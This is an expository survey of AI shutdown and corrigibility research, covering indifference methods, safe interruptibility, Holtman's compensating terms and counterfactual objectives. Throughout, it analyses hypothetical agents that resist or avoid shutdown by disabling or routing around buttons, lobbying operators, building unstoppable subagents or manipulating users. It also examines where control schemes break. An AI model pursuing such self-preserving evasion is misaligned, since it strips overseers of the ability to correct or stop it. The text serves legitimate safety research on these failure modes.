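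Carey and Everitt analyse a version called causal indifference, which they credit to Jessica Taylor. The agent maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)].

A causally indifferent agent can't gain anything by changing the probability of a press, because that probability doesn't appear in its objective, but it does plan for both a press and no press. If U_S counts the stranded residents, taking the lift apart scores 11 − 100 = −89, while leaving it alone scores 10 + 0 = 10. In the 2015 formula, the compensating term subtracts the expected value of U_S, so any damage that a shutdown would do cancels out of the agent's score. Causal indifference has no such subtraction, so the agent has a reason to prepare for being stopped.

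Fixed weights alone would not make an agent indifferent to the button. Arbital describes an AI that gives "no press" a weight of 0.75 and "press" a weight of 0.25, whatever their real probabilities, but conditions on the press in the ordinary way. In the example, an asteroid is 99% certain to hit the Earth. The AI commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and then acts as if it had reduced the chance of a strike to 25%. If the AI uses the do operator instead of ordinary conditioning, the position of the button carries no information about the asteroid, so the AI gains nothing from this plan.

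The do operator also discards information that the agent could use. Suppose the person in charge of the button usually presses it because she has smelled burning. An agent that treats the press as an outside intervention can't infer from it that there may be a fire, so its plan for shutting down includes no precautions against one. Arbital mentions a similar suspicion that the agent may misbehave because it ignores the real correlations between the press and everything else, and so gives the actual world a very low probability.

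Carey and Everitt point out that causal indifference also gives the agent no incentive to inform the human properly. If reporting a smell of burning lowers the robot's utility by 0.1 and affects only whether the operator presses the button, the robot gains nothing by reporting it, because its calculation treats the press as fixed. They prove that causal indifference can produce a shutdown instructable policy, but only by assuming that the agent's best policies keep the human vigilant and make it safe to stop the agent. For ordinary utility indifference, they must also assume that the agent can still obey after its first action, whatever that is. Even then, they can show only that the agent obeys the instructions it receives, not that it would obey any instruction the human might have given.

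### Indifference to events, rewards and policies

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, distinguish several things an agent might be indifferent to. They define rewards on full histories, which they call non-standard but necessary for some of their methods. In their main example, a reward depends on whether a guest at a concert was wearing a wristband when she reached the bar. This happens at a particular step of the run, so a reward based only on the current state may not capture it.

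A wristband is meant to show that a guest is old enough to drink. Half the guests are old enough, and judging by appearance gives the right answer two times out of three. A robot at the door can give each guest a wristband, refuse one, or check her ID, and it loses 1 each time it checks. A human then checks one guest in a hundred at random, corrects any mistake and fines the robot 1. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gets 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one. The robot gives everyone a wristband because it then expects 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it judged guests by their looks.

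The remedy for such an event is to make the reward depend on something the robot can't influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if its probability is the same under every policy. They first replace "she has a wristband" with "she would have a wristband if the robot always checked IDs", which depends only on her age. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough. However, the real wristband no longer controls what the robot does. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore don't recommend the method when people need an event to give them actual control over the agent, as a shutdown button should.

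Their alternative, the causal counterfactual, uses the random checks. Serving a drink now earns 1 if a human has checked the guest and found her old enough, loses 1 if the human found her too young, and earns 0 otherwise. The robot can't influence whom the human checks or how old the guests are. Unless it has received a fine, it also can't tell whether a check took place, so it has to treat every guest as possibly checked. The check overrides the robot's decision about the wristband, which makes it a physical counterpart of the do operator. Once the event is settled, the agent maximises the corresponding reward, so a human who adds or removes a wristband still determines what happens at the bar.

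Armstrong and O'Rourke also prove when an agent will act as if an event were impossible. Suppose the agent gets a constant reward c if event Z happens, and its normal reward R otherwise. Its expected reward is

c · P(Z) + (1 − P(Z)) · E[R | not Z].

If the agent can't affect P(Z), it can only improve E[R | not Z], so it behaves exactly like an agent that is certain Z won't happen. Armstrong prefers this to giving an AI a false belief, which might have unpredictable effects. But if the agent can affect P(Z), c has the same faults as a fixed shutdown reward.

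A change of reward calls for a different correction, because the agent has one goal before the change and another afterwards. At the moment of the change from R to R′, the agent receives

C = V*(R) − V(R′),

where V*(R) is the most it could still have expected from the old reward, and V(R′) is what it expects from the new one. Suppose the concert robot's reward changes from avoiding fines and ID checks at the door to serving drinks at the bar. A guest with a wristband will bring it 1 at the bar, but the correction subtracts 1 in advance. Extra wristbands therefore gain it nothing. Judging by looks costs it an average of 1/300 per guest in fines, and giving everyone a wristband costs 1/200, so it judges by looks.

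An agent with this correction doesn't prepare for its new goal. Armstrong proves that if it can gain 3 for its current goal today or 5 tomorrow, it will wait until tomorrow, even if it knows that its goal will change overnight and that it will then have no interest in collecting the 5. It will also sacrifice anything useful for its future goal in exchange for a tiny gain for its current one. For example, a robot that builds chairs today and will build tables tomorrow might burn the wood for the tables to save a minute. Armstrong calls this a feature of indifference, not a bug, but concedes that it may be undesirable.

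The correction is also fragile because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke note, an agent that deleted C would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than all of V(R′), which would make C more stable and probably leave the agent's behaviour the same.

Sometimes operators change an agent's policy but not its reward, for instance by taking over the controls for a while. This can affect what an agent learns if it estimates the value of each action from experience. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but an operator makes the agent take one worth 2. Q-learning, a standard learning rule, updates its estimates using the value of the best next action, 10, so the interruption has no effect on what the agent learns and needs no correction. Sarsa, another standard rule, uses the value of the action the agent actually took, 2, so the agent could learn to avoid situations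 in which operators step in. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that a corrective reward, here 8 if we ignore discounting, makes a Sarsa agent learn as if the old policy had continued.

### Indifference against sensible bets

Taking the lift apart is in effect a bad bet that nobody will press the button. The forum essay *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* asks whether any agent can be indifferent to an event and still bet sensibly on it. Let P be the event, such as a press, and U the utility that the agent should otherwise pursue. The essay states two conditions:

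- **Sane pure bets:** if actions A and B make P equally likely, and A has the higher expected U, the agent prefers A.
- **Weak indifference:** if A has a higher expected U than B given that P happens, and also given that P doesn't happen, the agent prefers A.

Weak indifference means that the agent won't give anything up to change the probability of P. Each condition seems reasonable, but together they lead to circular preferences.

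The proof uses a war between Northland and Southland. The agent should be indifferent to who wins, but it can bet on the result by sending a courier to either country. The courier is a persuasive pacifist, so the country he visits will probably surrender and has a 0.1 chance of winning. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
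|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Suppose the agent plans to send the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland. Under sane pure bets, it should bet on Southland instead, because this raises its expected utility from 0.1 to 0.8 without changing the chances of victory. Under weak indifference, it should then send that bet to Southland, because it gains 0.1 whoever wins. But with the courier in Southland, Northland will probably win, so under sane pure bets the agent should bet on Northland. Under weak indifference, it should then send this bet to Northland to save the fee, which is the plan it started with.

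A commenter applied the story to the shutdown problem. Sending the courier to Northland corresponds to alarming the people in charge enough that they will probably shut the agent down. Betting on Northland corresponds to starting long projects that pay off only if the agent isn't shut down. The essay also shows how to build a similar case for any utility function that doesn't value all outcomes equally.

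Replacing weak indifference with a simpler condition doesn't help. The simpler condition is that the agent is indifferent between two actions if they are equally good when P happens and equally good when it doesn't. Suppose A is better than B in both cases, and let C be an action with the same payoffs as A and the same probability of P as B. The agent prefers C to B by sane pure bets, and is indifferent between A and C by the simpler condition. It must therefore prefer A to B, as weak indifference requires.

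An agent that maximises a utility function over full histories can't have circular preferences, so it must sometimes violate one of the conditions. The 2015 formula violates the sane pure bets condition. In the essay's example, an agent that wants paperclips accepts a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, however likely a press is. It accepts the bet even if the bet stays in a sealed container until long after the press, so that the bet can't influence anyone.

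A defender could instead drop weak indifference, but then the agent will sometimes sacrifice some utility to make a press more or less likely, and the compensating term was supposed to remove that motive. One commenter argued that indifference is the wrong aim because a corrigible agent should want to be shut down if its users want that. Another replied that if such an agent also had an instrumental incentive to stay on, it would have a reason to influence what its users want. It could do this by being helpful or by letting them believe it is.

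The case for giving up sane pure bets seems stronger. The commenter who translated the courier story also described an AI whose task is to raise human intelligence. It can do careful research with people's cooperation, or release a virus that makes them more intelligent and makes them love the AI. The chance of a button press is close to zero either way, and the virus works sooner, so sane pure bets requires the AI to choose the virus. The condition depends only on the probability of a press, not on how the agent brought that probability about.

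Giving up the condition still leaves open how badly the agent will bet. The essay recommends looking for agents whose violations are limited and cause losses within known bounds. The 2015 formula fails this test, because the agent ignores any loss that follows a press, however large. The commenter proposed a weighted form of causal indifference:

λ_N · E[U_N | do(no press)] + λ_S · E[U_S | do(press)].

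With equal weights, and if U_S measures losses on the same scale as U_N, the agent turns down the paperclip bet. It still accepts a bet that wins 3 if nobody presses and loses 2 if somebody does, even when a press is 90% likely and the bet loses 1.5 on average. But it never risks losing more after a press than it could win without one. A designer who expects a press in one run out of ten could set the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent would bet sensibly whenever that estimate was right. The agent would reject the virus only if U_S counted a population that loves the AI as a failure to shut down properly, because do(no press) alone still favours the virus.

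## Keeping the button working: indifference over many steps

A compensating term removes an agent's reason to break its button, but it gives the agent no reason to fix a broken one. In the button example, a robot with such a term expects a utility of 10 if it ignores a broken button and 9 if it gives up 1 to repair it, even if the operators are certain to want to use the button.

The same arithmetic applies to successors. Suppose the robot builds a successor to do the job, and fitting it with a button lowers the plan's value by 1. The plan is worth 10 without the button and 9 with it, so the robot leaves the button out. It does so even if the successor would then keep running after the operators stop the first robot, and do damage worth 100, because the 2015 formula cancels out any loss that follows a press. If fitting the button had no effect on the plan's value, the robot would still be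 indifferent about fitting it.

### A way round the button

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines agents that can avoid being in a situation where a human could stop them. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI system learns what a human wants from what she does. Earlier work had shown that such a system will follow a shutdown instruction if the instruction is evidence of what she wants. Carey adds the possibility of a programming error. In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. With probability 0.1, a flipped sign in the system's reward function makes it value the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever she recommends. She then loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which adds 2.5 to her expected loss, more than she can expect to gain from the other cases.

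Hard-coding the system to obey a shutdown instruction solves this. The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the system has started on the risky one. She gets 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. But this works only if the system has to pass through the "button state", where she can give that order, because the faulty system takes a detour if there is one.

Carey then adds a simple compensating term: a system that shuts down receives the value it expected when it reached the button state. Suppose that value is 54. If the system loses 0.1 by taking the detour, the detour is worth 53.9, so the system goes through the button state and the human can stop it. If the system gains 0.1, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, the detour is worth 54.1, so the system takes it and the human loses 50 again. Carey thinks a small gain is as realistic as a small loss. The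 same comparison applies if the system can remove the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown.

A designer could instead set the compensation equal to what the system would get by avoiding shutdown, including by the detour. The system would then be exactly indifferent, but Carey objects that its choice would often be undefined because its actions would have equal utility. The human could break these ties, but they would arise whenever the system's actions affected the chance of a shutdown. The system would have to defer to her each time, which defeats the purpose of making it autonomous.

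Carey would prefer a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, attached to a system that has no incentive to remove it and a small incentive to keep it. Exact indifference can't provide the incentive to keep the module.

### A compensating term for many steps

Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* tries to make an agent protect its shutdown behaviour over a long run. The agent manages a car factory. At each step it can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric ones, or build 9 petrol cars and lobby for a button to be pressed earlier or later. A petrol car earns 2 before the press and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button after the sixth step.

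The agent's reward function is part of the world, so the agent or somebody else can change it. Each state of the world consists of r, the reward function stored in the agent, and x, everything else. Holtman assumes each state contains a complete record of the past, which makes summed reward as expressive as a utility function over full histories. When the agent plans, it scores the future by its present reward function but predicts its later actions from whatever reward function it will have by then.

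Let V(u; r, x) be the total reward, scored by u, that an agent storing r can expect from x onwards. The reward at each step is

R_N before the press,

R_S + f(x) at the press,

R_S afterwards,

where R_N rewards the normal task, R_S rewards the behaviour wanted after a press, and the compensating term is

f(x) = V(R_N; R_N, x) − V(R_S; R_S, x).

Suppose the factory never closes and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Building petrol cars forever under R_N is worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200, and building electric cars forever under R_S is worth 100. The compensating term is the difference, 100. The agent expects 100 + 100 = 200 from a press, the same as from carrying on, so it has no reason to give up a car in order to lobby.

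In Holtman's simulations, an agent without the term lobbied people to delay pressing the button, and if its lobbying was effective enough, they never pressed it. When the agent had the term, people pressed the button after the sixth step at every level of lobbying power shown.

The term also avoids the incentive to manage the news, because it isn't an average over the runs in which nobody presses the button. Holtman tested this with a gamble that yields 20 cars or none, and an arm that presses the button if the agent loses. An agent based on the 2015 formula took the gamble even with a 0.3 chance of winning. With Holtman's term, the agent considered only the odds and ignored the arm. It took the gamble when the odds were better than even, so it could still cause its own shutdown as a side effect if it lost.

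### What the agent protects

Unlike the 2015 formula, Holtman's term gives the agent a reason to preserve its own response to a button press. The term subtracts what an agent with the proper shutdown goal would achieve from that point, rather than what this agent will actually achieve, so the agent gets less utility if it has damaged its own response.

The example of the factory that never closes shows the difference. In the table, a subagent controls the second production line, which builds 10 petrol cars at each step, and a stop command takes effect immediately.

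| Before the press, the agent | Compensating term | Rewards after the press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| changes nothing | 200 − 100 = 100 | 100 | **200** |
| rewrites itself to go on building petrol cars | 200 − 100 = 100 | −200 | **−100** |
| builds a second line that obeys a stop command | 400 − 100 = 300 | 100 | **400** |
| builds a second line that never stops | 400 + 100 = 500 | −100 | **400** |

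As long as the button has some chance of being pressed, the agent won't rewrite itself to ignore a press. Holtman proves this in general, and the simulations show that the agent protects its behaviour rather than the exact text of its reward function. The agent was indifferent to raising the value of a petrol car after the press from −2 to 0.5, because it would still build electric cars, but it refused to raise the value to 1 or more.

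But the agent is indifferent between the two kinds of second line. A subagent belongs to x, so the harm it does after a press lowers both the rewards and the amount subtracted, and the two changes cancel out. For the same reason, the agent neglects equipment that it will need only after a press. In one simulation, it could have kept its ability to build electric cars by giving up one petrol car early on. It didn't, so it lost that ability three steps after the press and built nothing from then on.

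Holtman therefore adds a requirement to the five from 2015: the agent must maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for minimally successful shutdown behaviour. An extra term in R_N subtracts 10,000 at each step if an agent with the shutdown goal could expect less than 5 from that step onward. With this penalty, the agent gives up the petrol car and builds the line that can stop. The penalty doesn't depend on when anyone presses the button, so it creates no incentive to lobby.

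The penalty misses a subagent that builds only petrol engines, because R_S counts finished cars. Holtman expects an advanced agent to keep such subagents under control anyway, since it may want to use them for something else later. This is plausible for an agent unsure of its future plans, but Holtman assumes it rather than proving it. The formal proofs establish the first and fifth requirements, that the agent obeys a button press and otherwise does its task.

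The penalty depends on what an agent with the shutdown goal could achieve, not on whether pressing the button would still work, so it doesn't make the agent repair the button either. Holtman's simulations confirm that the button itself has little protection. The agent left the button alone if pressing or disabling it reduced car production in that step by 1%, was indifferent if production stayed the same, and pressed or disabled it if production rose by 1%.

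Holtman's answer is to make tampering not worth the effort. A remote centre could keep sending signed messages that permit the agent to keep using R_N, and the agent would treat their absence as a button press. A broken connection would then stop the agent instead of leaving it without a working button. The program that checks the messages would be inside the agent's computing core, where the agent's incentive to preserve its reward function would protect the program too. To disable this button, the agent would have to steal or crack the signing key, and Holtman expects it would lose more than it gained by doing so.

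### What a non-hostile universe has to be like

The proofs hold in what Holtman calls "non-hostile universes". The main condition is that one of the agent's best actions always leaves its reward function unchanged. This condition fails if a weasel chews through the wiring and the agent can't stop it, or if a magical cat offers the agent petrol cars in exchange for deleting its compensating term. In the simulation, the agent refused an offer of 4 cars but accepted an offer of 6, and then lobbied to delay the button press.

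Subtracting 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the price to 5,006 cars. But Holtman warns that a very large penalty makes an agent devote a lot of resources to protection against unlikely dangers such as meteorites. It also makes the agent easy to blackmail, since it will hand over two cars in response to a barely credible threat. The term "non-hostile" therefore excludes many situations an agent could face when dealing with people who want something from it.

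Another condition is that nothing outside the agent reacts to which reward function it stores. Otherwise the agent can gain from what Holtman calls "virtual self-sabotage". For example, it could build a device that stops electric car production if the stored function is R_S alone. The real agent stores the combined function, so the device never goes off. But the compensating term subtracts what an agent storing R_S would achieve, which the device reduces from 100 to 0. A press is now worth 200 + 100 = 300 instead of 200, so the agent lobbies for an early press.

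Shielding the core would hide the stored function from such a device. But an agent with a mistaken theory of physics might build a device that works only according to that theory, which would be enough to change its calculation. Holtman's better solution redefines the calculation so that the imagined agent stores the same function as the real one but acts on R_S. The device then detects no difference between them, and the proof no longer needs this condition.

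### Replacing the goal more than once

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, replaces the button with an input terminal through which people can upload a new reward function at any time. They no longer have to write a perfect shutdown goal before the agent starts. The agent's permanent reward function uses the latest upload and adds a compensating term at each change:

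new reward + V(old reward function) − V(new reward function).

Without this term, the agent would have an incentive to trick people into uploading a function with enormous rewards. Suppose the factory agent expects 200 and persuades someone to upload a function that gives a reward of 1,000 per step forever, which is worth 10,000. The term is 200 − 10,000 = −9,800, so the agent still expects 200.

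Holtman proves that the agent always takes the action that would be best if the currently uploaded goal were permanent. The agent is also indifferent to who controls future signals from the terminal, provided the terminal is suitably isolated from the rest of the world. If people upload a goal of building electric cars and later change back to petrol, the agent doesn't interfere, even if the change is a mistake.

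Some incentive to manipulate remains, as a reader pointed out in the forum discussion of *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*. The agent is indifferent to the update signal itself, but not to everything people do because they have sent it. It values an update by calculating the reward it would expect if it kept its old goal after people had used the terminal. In that scenario, people see the agent ignoring them and try to fix it. If their interference would reduce its expected reward from 200 to 150, the agent values the update at 150 and will give up as much as 50 to prevent it. Holtman replied that this seemed to be the remaining manipulation incentive in one of the paper's own examples.

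### Changing what the agent learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) leaves the reward function alone and changes how interruptions affect learning. In a simplified version of its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets nothing. Going out therefore gives an average reward of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The operators wanted to protect it from the rain, not discourage it from fetching boxes.

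Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. After a history h, the probability of action a is

θ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h).

Here π is the agent's own policy, π_INT is the policy imposed during an interruption, and I(h) indicates whether to interrupt after the history h. An attempted interruption takes effect with probability θ. An agent is safely interruptible if θ can rise towards 1 while the agent still learns to act as well as it could if nobody ever interrupted it again.

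Whether an agent meets this definition depends on its learning rule:

| Learner | Safely interruptible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | It learns from the best next action, not the imposed one |
| Sarsa | No | It learns from the action it actually took |
| Safe Sarsa | Yes | It learns from an action drawn from its own policy |
| AIXI | Not a good candidate | It may never learn to act optimally, because it explores too little |

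The positive results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume enough exploration and a finite environment in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any computable deterministic environment. This agent goes through a list of models, follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, groups policy gradient, one such method, with Sarsa as unsafe by default but sometimes fixable. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning at once.

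Exploration is also why θ has to start below 1. If operators always stopped the robot at the door, it could never learn what is outside. In the proof for the idealised agent, θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step t, so after a million steps an attempted interruption still fails about 7% of the time. This is a drawback in an emergency button, although the operators can try again at the next step.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) called Orseau and Armstrong's work a new angle of attack on corrigibility. Unlike a compensating term, their approach doesn't give the agent a utility function under which interruptions are harmless, so an agent that maximised the reward it would actually receive could still avoid them. In one of their examples, the agent can earn 1 per step where operators may interrupt it, or 0.9 per step where they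 can't. With each step counting half as much as the one before, these options are worth 2 and 1.8 if nobody interrupts. If at least half of the attempted interruptions succeed, the first option is worth less than 1.75, so a planner that accounts for interruptions chooses the second. Q-learning still chooses the first because its learning rule ignores the actions that interruptions impose.

The repair problem remains because, if interruptions don't affect what the agent learns, it has no reason to maintain the equipment for them and may learn to dismantle that equipment for a small reward. Orseau and Armstrong also note that an agent should prepare for a scheduled interruption, such as one at 2 a.m. every night, and that getting it to do so may need a completely different solution.

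### Planning with a deliberately wrong model

Holtman has argued in online discussions that these methods mostly solve the technical problem of corrigibility, in the 2015 sense of the word, if some remaining risk is acceptable. He describes his approach as making an agent plan with a false model of its own computing core, in which the stop button has no effect on the core's software. The agent works out the best action for that imaginary world and takes it in the real one, where the button works.

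Yudkowsky objects that such an agent may design the apparently useless button out of itself. He also doubts that the false belief would survive as the agent became more capable. He compares it to training an AI to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, which a much more intelligent version would start to recognize as false. Holtman answers that the false belief in his design is far narrower, because it concerns only the inside of the core. Designers can have the agent learn about the world outside the core, and add the false description of the core themselves. When a reader objected that this would work only until the agent looked at itself, Holtman replied that designers can choose whether the agent's planning uses what it learns about itself.

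The objection about belief seems weaker against the compensating term. An agent with that term can have an accurate model of its button. The agent in Holtman's factory predicts exactly when people will press the button, but acts as if nobody will because of how its utility function treats a press. Learning more about the button therefore gives it no reason to change. The false model can lead to the same actions, but it depends on the agent not learning that the model is false.

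Both versions require designers to separate the signal from the rest of the world. Holtman's proofs assume that the state is divided into the agent's stored goal or input signal and everything else. Turner doubted that anyone could reliably find an event such as "a human presses the button" in an advanced learning system's world model and distinguish it from a rock falling on the button. Holtman's design doesn't need that distinction because it stops the agent in both cases, though this occasionally causes a needless shutdown. This is a good solution for a button connected to a planner that people have built in separate parts, but it helps less with a trained network in which nobody can find the goal, the planner or the model of the core.

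Yudkowsky's point about the useless button applies to both versions, and Holtman accepts that the agent is indifferent to what happens to its button. He relies on further safety measures, such as the signed messages, to make tampering a net loss for the agent. Those measures have to keep working as the agent gets better at finding easy ways to tamper.

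## Objectives that depend on what would have happened otherwise

Two robots leave their shutdown buttons alone, nobody presses either button, and both robots finish their work. If the buttons had been pressed, the first robot would have stopped and the second would have kept working. Both robots have the same full history, "leave, no press, work", so every utility function over full histories assigns them the same utility, even though the operators had control over only the first.

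In a comment on TurnTrout's essay, the forum writer tailcalled called full-history utilities both too broad and too narrow. The two robots illustrate the claim that they are too narrow. Tailcalled considers utilities over states or observations too narrow for the same reason. In tailcalled's view, corrigibility depends on why an agent behaves as it does as well as on how it behaves.

### What an average over histories leaves out

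The example of the two robots is less damaging than it looks, because an agent chooses by expected utility over every history that might occur. Unless the agent is certain that nobody will press the button, the utility function fitted to the corrigible policy ranks the first robot's policy above the second's. A designer who knows the environment can reward obedience in this way in every possible history.

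However, we can't compare one branch with another by averaging over them. Suppose the operators ask a robot to go left or right, with equal probability. The designer wants to give a score of 1 to any policy under which the request decides where the robot goes, and 0 to any policy under which it makes no difference.

| Policy | After "left" | After "right" | Value the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
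| Obey | goes left | goes right | 1 |
| Do the opposite | goes right | goes left | 1 |
| Always left | goes left | goes left | 0 |
| Always right | goes right | goes right | 0 |

The pair "obey" and "do the opposite" produces the same four histories as the pair of fixed policies, each with the same probability. The two pairs must therefore have the same total expected utility, but the designer wants a total of 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second. Turner's mutual information measure gives these totals, in bits, because it is computed from the whole policy. This limit matters less for a shutdown button, since the designer knows that the robot should stop after a press and can score each branch separately.

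A fixed history utility also leaves out what the operators would have done if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a robot can hum while it works. In one building the operator doesn't mind, and she presses the shutdown button with probability 0.3 whether or not it hums. In another the humming alarms her and raises the probability to 0.9, so two thirds of the presses that follow humming happen only because of it. The history "hum, press, stop" is harmless in the first building, but in the second the robot has often provoked the press. A designer who knows which building the robot is in can give this history the right utility, but a designer who writes one utility function for both buildings can't, unless the history shows which building it is and the designer has planned for that. Turner's argument about final states also depends on a ranking that stays fixed while the environment changes.

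A utility over policies, which scores the agent's whole rule of behaviour, could express both kinds of fact if combined with a model of the environment. But tailcalled considered it far too general as well, because it can favour any policy, as Shah's construction can. A useful objective must pick out a few facts about what would happen otherwise and ignore the rest.

### Varying what people want instead of what they press

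In *Stop button*, tailcalled proposed the objective

B_s + V_f.

B is high if somebody presses the button and the AI shuts down as a result, and V is the original task utility. The AI evaluates B in a model of the world where people try to press the button (subscript s), and V in a model where nobody tries (subscript f).

Causal indifference also adds up two hypothetical cases, but it sets the position of the button directly. It therefore ignores anything that keeps people from reaching the button. In tailcalled's version only people's wish to press is set from outside, so the AI loses utility if that wish doesn't lead to a shutdown. Suppose a successful shutdown is worth 10 in the button example:

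| First action | Somebody tries to press | Nobody tries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 10 | **20** |
| Lock the room with the button | 0 | 9 | **9** |
| Provoke the operators | 10 | 9 | **19** |
| Press the button itself | 10 | 0 | **10** |

The robot also has a reason to repair a loose wire, which it didn't have with a compensating term. Ignoring the wire is worth 0 + 10 = 10, and repairing it, which subtracts 0.1, is worth 10 + 9.9 = 19.9.

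The objective has some odd side effects. Because a person might trip on the way to the button, the AI has a reason to watch people closely and press the button for them as soon as they want it pressed. It also has a reason to keep people alive, since a dead person can't try to press the button, and tailcalled worried that it might do so in conditions worse than death. The objective also doesn't cover delegation. In one of tailcalled's scenarios, the AI stops on command while its drones kill everyone, and both terms of the objective are still high.

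So8res, another forum user, raised a deeper problem in the discussion of *Stop button*. An AI trained only in worlds where something outside its control sets people's wishes may notice that real people react to what it does, which is a situation its training never covered. The reply was that the intervention can begin halfway through a training run, after the AI has alarmed people, so the AI also learns to stop for people who have good reasons to want it stopped.

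In a later essay, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled conceded that the objection is strong for anything richer than a single stop command. For example, an AI might be trained to order food for a meetup. In training, people voice preferences at random moments, and the AI treats what they say as evidence of which food it should bring. At a real meetup, people object just after the AI suggests something. If a random objection comes at such a moment one time in ten, six in a row would do so in one training run in a million. The AI could therefore dismiss a series of objections like this as reactions to itself and lose almost nothing in training. A single stop command avoids the problem because the AI shuts down before it has seen many reactions.

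### A definition with three conditions

Carey and Everitt use the hypothetical request in their definition of shutdown instructability instead of in the agent's utility. Its three conditions are obedience to shutdown requests, vigilance on the human's part, and caution, which means that stopping the system leaves her no worse off than the neutral baseline. They write obedience as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

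where H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, and S = 0 that the system and all its subagents have stopped. The do operator supposes a request even if she would never make one. It therefore separates the two robots with identical histories. Carey and Everitt also define a weak version, which demands only that the system never ignores a request she actually makes. The disobedient robot passes that test if nobody ever asks it to stop.

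The guarantee against an expected loss needs all three conditions, as a numerical example shows. Suppose an operator watches a gauge. With probability 0.7 it reads normal and the robot's work is worth 4 to her. With probability 0.3 it reads high and the work will cause a flood worth −20. Stopping the robot is worth 0. If she is vigilant and the robot obeys, her expected value is 0.7 · 4 + 0.3 · 0 = 2.8. If the robot hides the gauge or ignores her, it is 0.7 · 4 − 0.3 · 20 = −3.2. It is also −3.2 if the robot obeys but has made itself so indispensable that stopping it would be worth −30, because she then rightly prefers the flood when the gauge reads high. The caution condition rules out this robot.

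Obedience and vigilance also protect the human if she changes her mind. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy has both properties exactly when it leaves her at least as well off as an immediate shutdown would, under every change in her values and behaviour that keeps her vigilant. They contrast such a policy with a chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of what she says. The chatbot has worked out what she wants and stops whenever stopping is best for her, so it serves her well as long as she cares about the result. If she comes to care about being obeyed, the chatbot is worth −1 to her, which is less than the 0 she would get by shutting it down.

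Carey and Everitt present an algorithm in which the agent maximises any reward subject to the three conditions. The algorithm is sound by definition, but like the definition, it relies on the human's own utility, and vigilance has to hold with probability one. For the caution condition, they suggest methods that limit an agent's effects without requiring knowledge of what people value, such as attainable utility preservation.

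### Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

Turner's penalty for changing what the agent could achieve is meant to accompany a partial goal, such as crossing a room, as he explained in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the reward for action a in state s as

R(s, a) − (λ / scale) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

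Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward i the agent could expect to get after taking action a in state s, and the sum covers all the auxiliary rewards. These rewards don't have to be related to what people want. In the experiments the researchers drew them at random, and in one environment five were enough. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale keeps the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

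Suppose a robot could get 8, 5 and 7 of three auxiliary rewards while it is on, and none once it is off. Let λ / scale be 1/2. If the operators will shut it down unless it acts, disabling the shutdown button changes the three values by 20 in total, which gives a penalty of 10. Disabling the button is then worth 9 − 10 = −1 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the robot accepts the shutdown. If the operators would leave it on, pressing the shutdown button itself also changes the values by 20, so the same penalty gives the robot a reason not to press it.

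The penalty has to count increases as well as decreases, because disabling the button raises the three values from 0 to their normal levels. If the penalty counted only decreases, the robot could disable the button without being penalized.

The protection is weaker if shutdown is delayed. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that shuts down unless it disables its switch within the first two steps, with a single auxiliary reward of 1 for each step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step gives an auxiliary value of 250. Doing nothing gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. In a small grid environment of this kind, an agent that used the method without a model of its environment disabled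 the switch. Turner and colleagues address this by giving the agent a model and comparing what happens if it does nothing for several steps after each action.

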